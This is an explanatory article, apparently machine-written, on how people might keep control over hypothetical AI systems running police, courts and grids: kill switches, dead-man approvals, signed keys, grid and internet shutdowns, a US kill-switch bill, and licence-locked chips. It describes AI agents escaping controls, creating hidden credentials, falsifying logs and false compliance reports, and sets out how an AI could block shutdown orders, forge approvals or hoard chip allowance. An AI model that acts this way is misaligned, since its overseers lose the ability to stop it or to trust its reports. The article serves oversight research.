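# Human levers over AI enforcers: kill switches, key custody and dead-man arrangements

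## What a human lever over AI enforcers is

A human lever over AI enforcers is a way for people to disable or penalize AI systems without the systems' cooperation. An AI enforcer is an AI system that does the work of police, soldiers, courts or infrastructure operators, so people's legal claims depend on its compliance. The term applies to a hypothetical future in which AI systems do nearly all of this work while people still own property and hold the offices of state. Engineers have proposed some of the hardware a lever would need, and people have held keys, switches and threats over one another in the past. Nobody has tried these methods on AI enforcers, because no AI enforcers exist yet.

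### A court order that nobody carries out

Suppose a pension fund for retired teachers, run by human trustees, owns a third of a freight company. AI systems manage the company, and one year they stop paying the dividend that its charter promises to shareholders. The fund sues, and a human judge orders the company to pay it $400 million within thirty days. The company pays nothing by the deadline.

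In an ordinary country, the trustees' lawyers would take the judgment to the company's bank, which would freeze its accounts, or to court officers, who would seize its lorries. If guards blocked the depot gate, the police would come, and the army could back them up. In this case, AI systems run the bank's payments, the court officers' service, the police, the army and the grid that powers the depots. All of them receive the order and none acts on it. The judge can find the company in contempt, and the interior minister, who is also human, can instruct the police to go in, but those orders go to AI systems too.

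Present practice is far from this. In 2026 the US military used the targeting platform Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the platform existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that over 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research. US police use AI to sort and search evidence, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. For the power grid, the electricity research institute EPRI (2026) offers a tool that ranks alarms for control-room staff, and *Market Insight*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix, describes real-time autonomous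 control as still limited.

People still give the orders in all of these settings, but their position could weaken without any machine refusing anything. Going by the Maven figure, a commander who switched the platform off would lose about nine tenths of the pace.

### Right, authority and the ability to compel

The pension fund has a legal right, meaning a claim that the law recognises. The judge and the minister have formal authority, meaning that the law entitles them to issue orders and obliges others to follow them. None of them has the physical ability to compel, meaning the ability to bring about a result when the other side resists. In a working state, legal right, formal authority and the ability to compel go together, so hardly anyone needs to distinguish them.

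Lawyers have long known that courts hold only some of the powers needed to enforce a decision. In *The Federalist 78*, an essay defending the proposed US constitution, Hamilton (1788) described the judiciary as having "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and as dependent on the executive to give its judgments effect. He could assume that the executive controlled the use of force. The interior minister in the pension fund's case holds office but has no such control, and so is in the same position as the courts Hamilton described.

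In Hamilton's day, enforcement depended on many people, any of whom could refuse to take part. A ruler who wanted to defy the courts needed soldiers and constables willing to go along. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that automation removes this check, because a largely automated police force needs far fewer people and its commander has fewer officers to win over. At the extreme, one person in control of the system could dominate an area with no human allies. In *Superintelligence and Law*, a law article on how advanced AI could change legal institutions, Kolt (2026) also sees power concentrating in whichever companies or governments control the enforcing systems. Kolt adds that if humans lose that control, AI agents may themselves direct how they enforce the law.

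The police in the pension fund's case may be ignoring the minister because someone else commands them or because nobody does. Knowing which matters a great deal when deciding whom to threaten, but less to the trustees, who cannot collect either way unless AI systems keep honouring contracts out of self-interest, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hopes they will.

### The four parts of a lever

Most state punishments do not count as levers here, because they need somebody to carry them out. Kolt lists the sanctions that a legal system might apply to AI agents that break the law: disabling or deregistering them, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. In the freight company's case, confiscation needs court officers, who are AI systems. Deregistration works only if banks and ports turn away unregistered agents, and AI systems run those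 too. Disabling or destroying an agent still counts as a lever if people can do it by hand or with a device that no AI enforcer operates.

Suppose human engineers still staff one electrical substation, which feeds the data centre where the police systems run. Whether this is a lever, and how good a lever, depends on what it stops, who holds it, what sets it off, and what those threatened by it expect.

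A lever rarely stops what people expect it to. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. If the police systems also run in two other data centres, cutting power at the substation would stop perhaps a third of them, and the rest may take over the load. A lever's coverage is the share of the relevant computing power that it can stop. A lever can also stop too much, since the same building may house the software that dispatches ambulances.

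Whoever can physically operate a lever holds it, whether or not they have legal authority over it. The minister may have the legal power to order the electricity supply cut, but the engineers operate the breakers. If the order has to reach them over a telephone network that AI systems run, the minister has no lever unless those systems transmit the order. The engineers do have one, and they could also pull it against the minister's wishes.

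A decision, an alarm or a silence may trigger the lever. An alarm is only as reliable as its detector. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses AI to monitor its AI systems for sabotage. Axios reports that in a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run past the monitor ten times, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. A switch wired to that monitor would not have been triggered by those 20 attacks. The attacks were built to be hard to spot, so the results don't show how often the monitor misses ordinary misbehaviour, but a capable AI enforcer trying to avoid a shutdown would presumably choose attacks that are hard to spot.

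The remaining part is credibility, meaning whether those threatened expect the lever to be used and to work. It is easy to leave out because it involves no hardware, but it might be what gets the pension fund its money. Cutting power to the police does not transfer 400 million dollars to anyone. Humans can use the outage to send in their own bailiffs, if they still have any. Otherwise, the switch is useful because the systems running the company, or the people behind them, foresee the outage and pay to avoid it. For an AI system, expecting the outage only requires predicting what humans will do and changing its conduct as a result, and need not involve anything like fear. Kolt doubts that even this is safe to assume, since the motives of AI agents may differ markedly from those of the people and corporations that legal sanctions were designed for.

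### Stopping, withholding and retaliating

A lever can act on an AI enforcer in three ways, and arguments about "kill switches" often run them together.

Stopping a system means intervening while it runs, for example by opening a breaker or revoking its passwords. Companies already have such procedures for their own products. After AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule under which an AI monitor alerts staff to behaviour that looks dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios describes both the rule and the product, but neither was designed for a case in which the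 AI system being stopped controls the operator's own network.

Humans can withhold permission by doing nothing, provided the system was built so that it cannot continue without approval. The main example is proposals for chips that stop working when a signed licence expires.

Retaliation leaves the system running and punishes somebody for what the system did. The humans in the freight case might wreck the company's warehouses, or withhold spare processors that they still control. Retaliation can reach targets that no switch is connected to, but it comes after the harm, so it is useful only as a deterrent. It also looks much more like war than shutting the system down does.

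### Command-off and default-off switches

A command-off switch stops a system only when humans send an order, like the red button at the bottom of an escalator. A default-off switch, commonly called a dead-man switch, stops a system unless humans keep approving it. On a lawnmower with a bar on its handle, for example, the blade turns only while the user grips the bar. Trains have long carried dead-man switches so that the locomotive stops if the driver collapses.

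If the wire behind the escalator's button breaks, the escalator keeps going, but if the cable behind the mower's bar breaks, the mower stops. An AI enforcer trying to keep running would therefore attack the two kinds of switch differently. To defeat a command-off switch, it would only need to block the order or isolate the few people who can give it. A default-off switch stops the machine when approvals stop arriving, so the enforcer would have to keep them coming by forging them or coercing the people who issue them, or else alter the machine so that it no longer checks for them. Taping down a mower's bar is an example of the last method.

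*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for off-switches inside AI chips. The design uses the default-off form because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded by someone, and not connected to the internet. A chip that needs fresh approval to keep running will stop in that situation without anybody having to find it.

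A default-off switch can also stop a system by accident. If a storm cuts the link or a clerk forgets to renew approval, the AI police shut down even though there is no dispute. Designers reduce this risk with a grace period, the time a system keeps running after human approval stops. A longer grace period makes accidental shutdowns rarer, but it also gives a defiant system more time to act before it loses power.

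### How a machine can tell a real approval from a forged one

Both kinds of switch need the machine to recognise a genuine instruction. This hardly matters for an escalator, but if a police system obeyed any message reading "stop" or "carry on", anyone able to send one could halt the system or keep it running. The usual solution is a public-key signature.

The signer, say the interior minister, has a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The minister keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone can use the public key to check the signature. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes the steps. Software first reduces the message ("the police systems may run until noon on Friday") to a short digest of fixed length, which changes if even one character of the message does. It then combines the digest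 with the private key to produce the signature. The receiving machine makes its own digest of the message and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone has changed "Friday" to "Sunday", the check fails.

Digital signatures suit a lever well because signing and checking use different keys. An AI enforcer can read, copy and study the public key without gaining the ability to sign. Petrie similarly notes that a chip that holds only a public key contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

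Digital signatures protect authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, according to NIST's *digital signature*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, so everyone, including AI enforcers, can read when an approval expires. A valid signature also doesn't show by itself that an approval is new. In Petrie's design, the chip generates a random number for each request, and the approval must match it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it or whether they did so willingly. Whoever steals the minister's private key can approve the police systems for as long as the machines accept that key, and a minister forced to sign at gunpoint still produces a valid signature.

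### Three tests

Before the pension fund can rely on a lever, it has to know whether the lever works, whether humans would use it, and whether it will last.

Whether a lever works depends partly on engineering. It needs enough coverage, orders that get through, and approvals that nobody can forge. It must also work against an opponent that can plan. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them, and Kolt warns that disabling agents more capable than humans may be impossible in practice. A successful demonstration on a cooperative system is little evidence that the lever would stop a hostile one.

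Whether humans would use the lever depends on who would suffer if they did. The minister has to weigh one fund's dividend against a city having no police for a week, and the freight company's managers can make the same comparison. Reluctance can also arise much earlier, during development. Kolt expects that developers may not want to build in sanctions that could lose them business, in which case humans would have no lever to use.

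A human lever over AI enforcers that was sound when installed can decay over the years without anyone noticing, because nobody pulls it in the meantime. Keys leak, companies replace old chips with new ones, and the engineers who know the substation retire.

The tests also conflict with one another. A lever broad enough that no police system can escape it would probably shut off hospitals and water pumps too, and few ministers would then be willing to use it. A switch precise enough to halt one agent at the freight company would cause little disruption, so people might use it often. But that switch has to be software that can tell agents apart, and in the pension fund's case AI systems run the machines that would host it.

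## Cutting power and networks, and who can order it

When people imagine stopping an AI system by force, they usually think of cutting its electricity, as the engineers at the pension fund's substation could. US officials would struggle to do this today, even with human police and utilities to call on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, finds that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

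*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse, where a human operator is behind the harm and a court can give that person orders. AI police that ignore the interior minister could be a case of either, depending on whether somebody else commands them.

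### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
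| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, landlords of shared data centres | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
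| 6. Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

There is already some evidence of problems with the lowest-level controls. In tests, AI agents have shown signs of being able to evade monitoring, and agents have acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the rest with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to control the finished agent or shut it down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has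 a full list of what to revoke. It also extracts payments, which it labels consulting fees, and sends the firm falsified logs that show nothing wrong.

They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The law matters most when the danger is serious enough to justify a shutdown but too limited for anyone to feel free to ignore procedure. A dispute over a teachers' dividend, with police who otherwise do their jobs, falls well within that range.

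Cutting the power becomes relevant only when the earlier steps fail. That can happen because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone. Colgan and colleagues reject treating these failures as independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the shutdown, compromising the computers that carry the order, or feeding its operators false readings. If each failure had a one in ten chance, multiplying the probabilities would give a one in ten thousand chance of all four together. That estimate would be far too low, because a hostile system would try to bring about the combination.

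### Finding the machines and keeping them off

The white paper identifies five failure modes for a power shutdown, including difficulty locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Locating a system is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. This might be less of a problem at first for AI enforcers, since a police force's data centres would presumably appear in contracts and building permits. Any spare capacity the police systems acquired later would be harder to find.

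Backup power defeats the plan to cut a data centre's electricity even when its address is known. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Any well-run site should be expected to do the same, with or without a hostile AI inside. Engineers can open the breaker at the substation, but somebody also has to enter the data centre's grounds and stop the generators, or keep fuel from reaching them. In the pension fund scenario, AI systems run the freight company that delivers the fuel and the police who guard the gate.

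Grid operators are coming to rely on that backup. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, has proposed an emergency procedure that would force data centres onto their own generators when supply runs dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. Under such a scheme, data centres would have to be ready to lose grid power routinely. This is sensible for households, who would otherwise lose power first, but it would make cutting power at the substation a less effective way to shut down a data centre.

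Colgan and colleagues consider only systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They state this as the main limit of their analysis in a footnote, where they also note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If a system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting its power or network access is unlikely to work.

Cutting the power has to take less time than the system needs to start up elsewhere. That includes the time to notice the problem, obtain an order and, if nobody can reach the generators, wait for their fuel to run out. Suppose the minister's staff take two days to be sure that the police are disobeying, a court takes another day to issue an order, and the generators run for two more. The police systems then have five days to copy themselves. A faster court would save at most one day, while sending people to shut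 off the generators would save two.

### The law favours keeping the power on

US electricity law developed to keep customers supplied. *Allocating Electricity* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the law's founding premises as a duty on utilities to serve every customer in their territory and an expectation that supply will always meet demand. A utility that disconnected a paying data centre because an official phoned would be acting against that duty, and its lawyers would probably want an order they could cite.

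The best-known federal emergency power over electricity doesn't clearly allow officials to disconnect customers. The law article *The President and the Power Grid* explains that section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act authorises the Department of Energy to order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission facilities in wartime or an emergency. An official who wanted to use it to disconnect a customer would have to read the power to connect as including a power to disconnect. PJM said that it lacks the authority to curtail power to data centres and would need others to cooperate.

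Governments do stretch emergency powers, however. The Department of Energy used section 202(c) for the Campbell power plant after state and federal regulators had determined that the grid did not need it, and litigation over the costs followed. A determined administration might stretch its powers in the same way to cut off a data centre, and leave the courts to rule on it afterwards. This would work only if the utility obeyed a doubtful order at once, and a utility with a duty to serve has a legitimate reason to wait.

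For these reasons Colgan and colleagues regard the grid as a weak backstop at best. They think the realistic way to get a shutdown, if private firms won't act voluntarily, is for a court to order the data centre's operator to switch off. In today's United States the operator would very likely comply, since marshals could come to enforce the order. The pension fund already has a court order, but nobody comes to enforce it.

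### Pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter programs

Cutting power site by site makes little sense against a system that has spread to servers in many countries. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the think tank RAND, told Vox that in discussions of such cases "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, works out the conditions for three of these options to succeed. He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He left out cutting power to data centres, because it is too local, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

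The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead in space, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage the small components attached to it, and longer wires pick up more. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and Vermeer thinks the construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. The pulse could therefore leave the processors intact while wrecking the transmission lines that people also depend on.

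It would also take many warheads. Each explosion produces a field above 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. Other nuclear powers would be unable to distinguish them from a first strike and might respond in kind.

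Vermeer adds that the attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it. This condition looks particularly hard to meet against AI enforcers. Armed forces have long had standards for shielding their critical equipment, while hospitals mostly haven't, so an AI-run army might survive an electromagnetic pulse better than the people who ordered it. Those people would also need their own missile crews, since AI systems would be running the armed forces.

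A global internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to shut the internet down.

Networks use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To make that happen, the US government would have to control almost all of those carriers, but most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list. Automated monitoring might also restore the announcements.

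The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, of which nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If every root server went down, stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. Names exist for people's convenience, so an AI system could bypass them and use the numerical addresses directly.

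The third method is to disconnect the hardware. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private links between large companies would survive. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale.

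Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, without the internet to organise the search. The shutdown would also badly disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety, and factory and utility control systems. It might barely affect an AI police force with its own cables between stations, but the interior minister would have trouble finding out which stations were still loyal.

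Vermeer's last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power on pointless calculations, and hunter/killer AI, which would track the rogue system down and delete it. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but people could lose control of them as well. An off switch built into the vermin would let people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter/killer AI may be unable to win while staying under human control, because the restrictions that keep it safe would also handicap it against an opponent that has none. But people could give it an advantage by letting it run on whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for machines.

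That advantage disappears against AI enforcers, which would have their own data centres from the start. A hunter powerful enough to beat an AI police force would in effect be a new AI police force. People would depend on its compliance just as they had depended on the old one's, so it isn't a lever in the sense used here, though it might be a useful ally.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. He considers the counter-AI programs more promising but highly speculative. He puts more weight on planning and coordination before a crisis, which would create options that nobody could improvise during one. Officials who rehearse such a crisis seem to agree. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises built around a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized having a detailed response plan ready beforehand,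 quick AI and cyber analysis, and sturdier infrastructure.

In some cases, no plan may be able to restore control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. That advice applies before a society hands its police and power grid to AI, while people can still decide which systems to keep out of its reach.

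### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main attempt to give the US government legal power to shut down AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI had announced two days earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together caused the breach at Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

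The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Those companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

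The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and pursuit of a goal that the system's developer or operator did not intend. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because an incident must already have occurred, although concealment qualifies even if nobody was hurt.

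On receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this does not suspend the order, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken shutdown reversible, which should make officials more willing to order shutdowns, but it also means that somebody could restart the system.

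It's not clear that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the models escaped that environment. A company could answer that the whole episode was structured testing that went wrong. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, the unreleased model also wouldn't meet it, because nobody had bought it yet. The Secretary could deal with the revenue threshold by rule, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and systems. Only Congress could change the testing exemption, because it is part of the definition of a covered incident.

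The bill also wouldn't stop the agent in the white paper's hypothetical case. The mid-sized firm that runs the hacking agent probably earns less than $500 million from it, so the firm would have no obligations to the government under the bill. The developer of the underlying model is presumably large enough to be covered, but it doesn't control the agent and couldn't obey an order to shut the agent down.

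According to PolicyRisk, the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, nine Democrats and two Republicans, as of 5 October 2026 and had not received a roll-call vote.

Supporters argue that the government has no proper tool for the job. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* notes that companies have no general duty to keep a means of shutting their systems off. Lieu points out that when the Department of Commerce wanted to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, it had to use an export law, which he calls awkward. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC the month before that the industry had a gas pedal and no brake.

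Switching off a model by government order could disrupt everyone who depends on it, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for business customers. The bill partly addresses it by requiring orders to be proportionate to the incident. When writing its rules, the department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as a graduated approach that starts with slowing a system down and can include moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. A workable backup may not exist, however, and the bill doesn't directly require anyone to build one.

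Colgan and colleagues object instead that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism only partly applies to H.R. 9917, which requires companies to maintain the means of stopping their own models. If a company refuses to use those means, the bill provides for fines and a civil suit, but it gives officials no way to stop the model themselves. A fine or a suit also would not stop a model that the company could no longer control.

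### An order to a company that AI runs

The bill authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order and leaves the company to carry it out. That is a reasonable way to regulate a company with human managers, who worry about fines and prosecution and can speak in person to the people running the servers.

Suppose the interior ministry uses a police model hosted by a large AI company, and the Secretary orders the company to shut it down. (The ministry would not be a covered entity if it ran its own copy, earned nothing from it and didn't offer it to anyone.) AI systems manage the company and operate its servers. They receive the order, as the freight company's managers received the judge's, but the police model keeps running. The company then sends the Secretary a message saying that the model is off.

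The bill partly addresses the risk of a false confirmation by requiring the department to verify compliance through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Telemetry is data that the company's own machines send out, and the agent in the white paper's example falsified that kind of record. An inspection is better evidence if a person carries it out. If AI systems staff the inspectorate, the Secretary is relying on one AI system's report that another has complied. That report could be worthless even if the two systems aren't conspiring, because they might be copies of the same model with the same flaw.

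If the Secretary finds out anyway, the bill allows a fine of $20 million a day, which would exceed the unpaid dividend of $400 million after three weeks. But the fine would be another claim for money against a company that doesn't pay claims. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue in a federal district court, where a judge may order the company to comply. The government would then be a plaintiff in the same position the retired teachers were in at the start.

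Every step on the ladder relies on some organisation to act, whether a developer, a data-centre operator, a carrier or a utility, and in this world AI systems run all of them. It therefore matters which steps a human could still carry out by hand. Revoking credentials isn't one of them, because it happens inside the company's software. Cutting every network cable is physically simple but involves many companies and many buildings. Disconnecting the power requires the fewest people, since a small crew can open the breakers and another can stop the generators. Humans may therefore be able to keep control of this step for longest, although Colgan and colleagues have good reasons for placing it last.

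To make cutting power a usable lever, people would have to arrange several things while AI systems still let them. They would need crews at the breakers and generators of every site that runs the police, which in the earlier example means three data centres. The crews would have to act at nearly the same moment, because any site left running could take over the others' work. They would need a way to communicate without an AI-run telephone network, and someone at each site to check in person that the machines had stopped. They would also need legal authority, granted in advance, to act on the minister's word without waiting for the utility. H.R. 9917 provides none of this, because its sponsors wrote it for companies that people still run.

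## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Some engineers have proposed AI chips that stop computing when their signed licence runs out and no new one arrives. If all the police systems' chips had this lock and the interior minister's staff issued the licences, the staff could stop the systems by not signing new licences. They wouldn't have to find every building the systems ran in and get crews to the breakers and generators, as they would to cut the power.

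### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

Some manufacturers already sell machines that can be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. In May of that year, CNN reported that they had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million and shipped some of it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the people who now had the combine harvesters tried to start them, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

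The troops had guns and full possession of the harvesters, just as AI police would have full possession of their own chips, but the lock still kept the harvesters from running. It didn't get them back to Melitopol, though. According to CNN's source, the people holding them were looking for experts to get around the lock, and they could have sold the harvesters for parts if that failed.

The harvesters had a command-off switch, which locked them only if an order got through. If the thieves had disconnected the antennas first, the order would presumably never have arrived. A hidden and shielded AI chip would be just as hard to reach, which is why Petrie's switch is default-off. The sender of an "off" order also can't tell whether a silent chip has stopped or never received the order. A default-off chip stops unless it receives a renewed licence, so the people hiding it have to bring one in,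 and they can't forge it.

### From a random number to a halted chip

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks among the ordinary circuits of an AI chip. Each block works independently and performs a minor task that the chip needs to function.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its task. It generates a random number 128 bits long and sends it out.
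2. The chip's owner collects the numbers from all the blocks and passes them to the authoriser, Petrie's term for whoever holds the private key. Any channel will do, including a storage device that somebody carries by hand.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with the private key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block uses a public key to check the signature, and also checks that the licence matches the number it generated. The manufacturer has wired the public key into the circuit, so no software update can replace it.
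5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts its task until another valid licence arrives.

The task can be very simple. In one of Petrie's examples, a switch sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A chip with a few thousand dead switches would misroute data and produce wrong answers. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender must succeed every time.

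The allowance is counted in work done rather than hours passed, so an idle chip keeps what it has left unless it is switched off, which wipes the allowance. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a related design, where an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up running time, and suggests requiring usage reports. An AI police force that expected the minister to stop signing could leave some of its chips idle for a few weeks and run on them afterwards. It couldn't stockpile licences, because each one works only for a number that a block has already generated and is waiting to have signed.

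### Whether the same number could come up twice

If a block ever generated a number that the authoriser had already signed, the chip's owner could use the old licence again. Petrie estimates the risk in a footnote by assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. The footnote gives a total of 36 trillion licences, but its factors multiply to a tenth of that:

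1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion

The printed total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a figure Petrie uses elsewhere. The slip makes no practical difference, because a 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The chance that a new number matches one of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁶, rather than Petrie's 1 in 10²⁵.

Suppose an attacker controlled all million chips, kept every licence ever issued, and made each of the billion blocks generate a new number every second. They would wait about three billion years on average for a single match, which would refill one block once.

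All of this assumes the numbers are random. A faulty or sabotaged generator could start repeating numbers within days. Petrie proposes mixing several sources of randomness in each block, and giving some blocks a different design that combines a fixed identity number with a running count of licences.

### What ten thousand blocks would cost

Most of a security block is the circuitry that checks signatures. A compact version of this circuitry needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. With 1,000 blocks, the share would be 0.05%.

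Silicon is therefore not the main expense. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and a flaw in the blocks could halt chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the chips in use, which would have no blocks.

The operator also has to send the random numbers out of the facility. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, though 1,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 16 kilobytes and 10,000 come to 160. All of these amounts are tiny for a data centre, but an operator that has kept a facility off the internet for security may not want to send out any data it can't interpret.

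### Ways to attack the lock

People might attack the chip itself by reusing an old licence, running calculations through parts that no block controls, disturbing the circuits so that a check gives the wrong result, or physically altering the blocks. They could also corrupt the design before the factory makes it, or find a weakness in the mathematics of the signature. Petrie's main defence is the number of blocks, since a trick that works on one block has to work on thousands. The design can also mix blocks that rely on different kinds of mathematics, including some that use no cryptography, so that a single weakness doesn't defeat them all. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to guard against sabotage at the factory.

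Other attacks would not require tampering with the chip. An attacker could steal the private key and issue unlimited licences, destroy every copy of the key so that no chip ever runs again, or cut the link that carries the licences. As defences, Petrie proposes secure storage, backups in several places, a different key for each batch of chips, and a quorum of parties who must sign together. Licences that last for days would leave time to repair a broken link.

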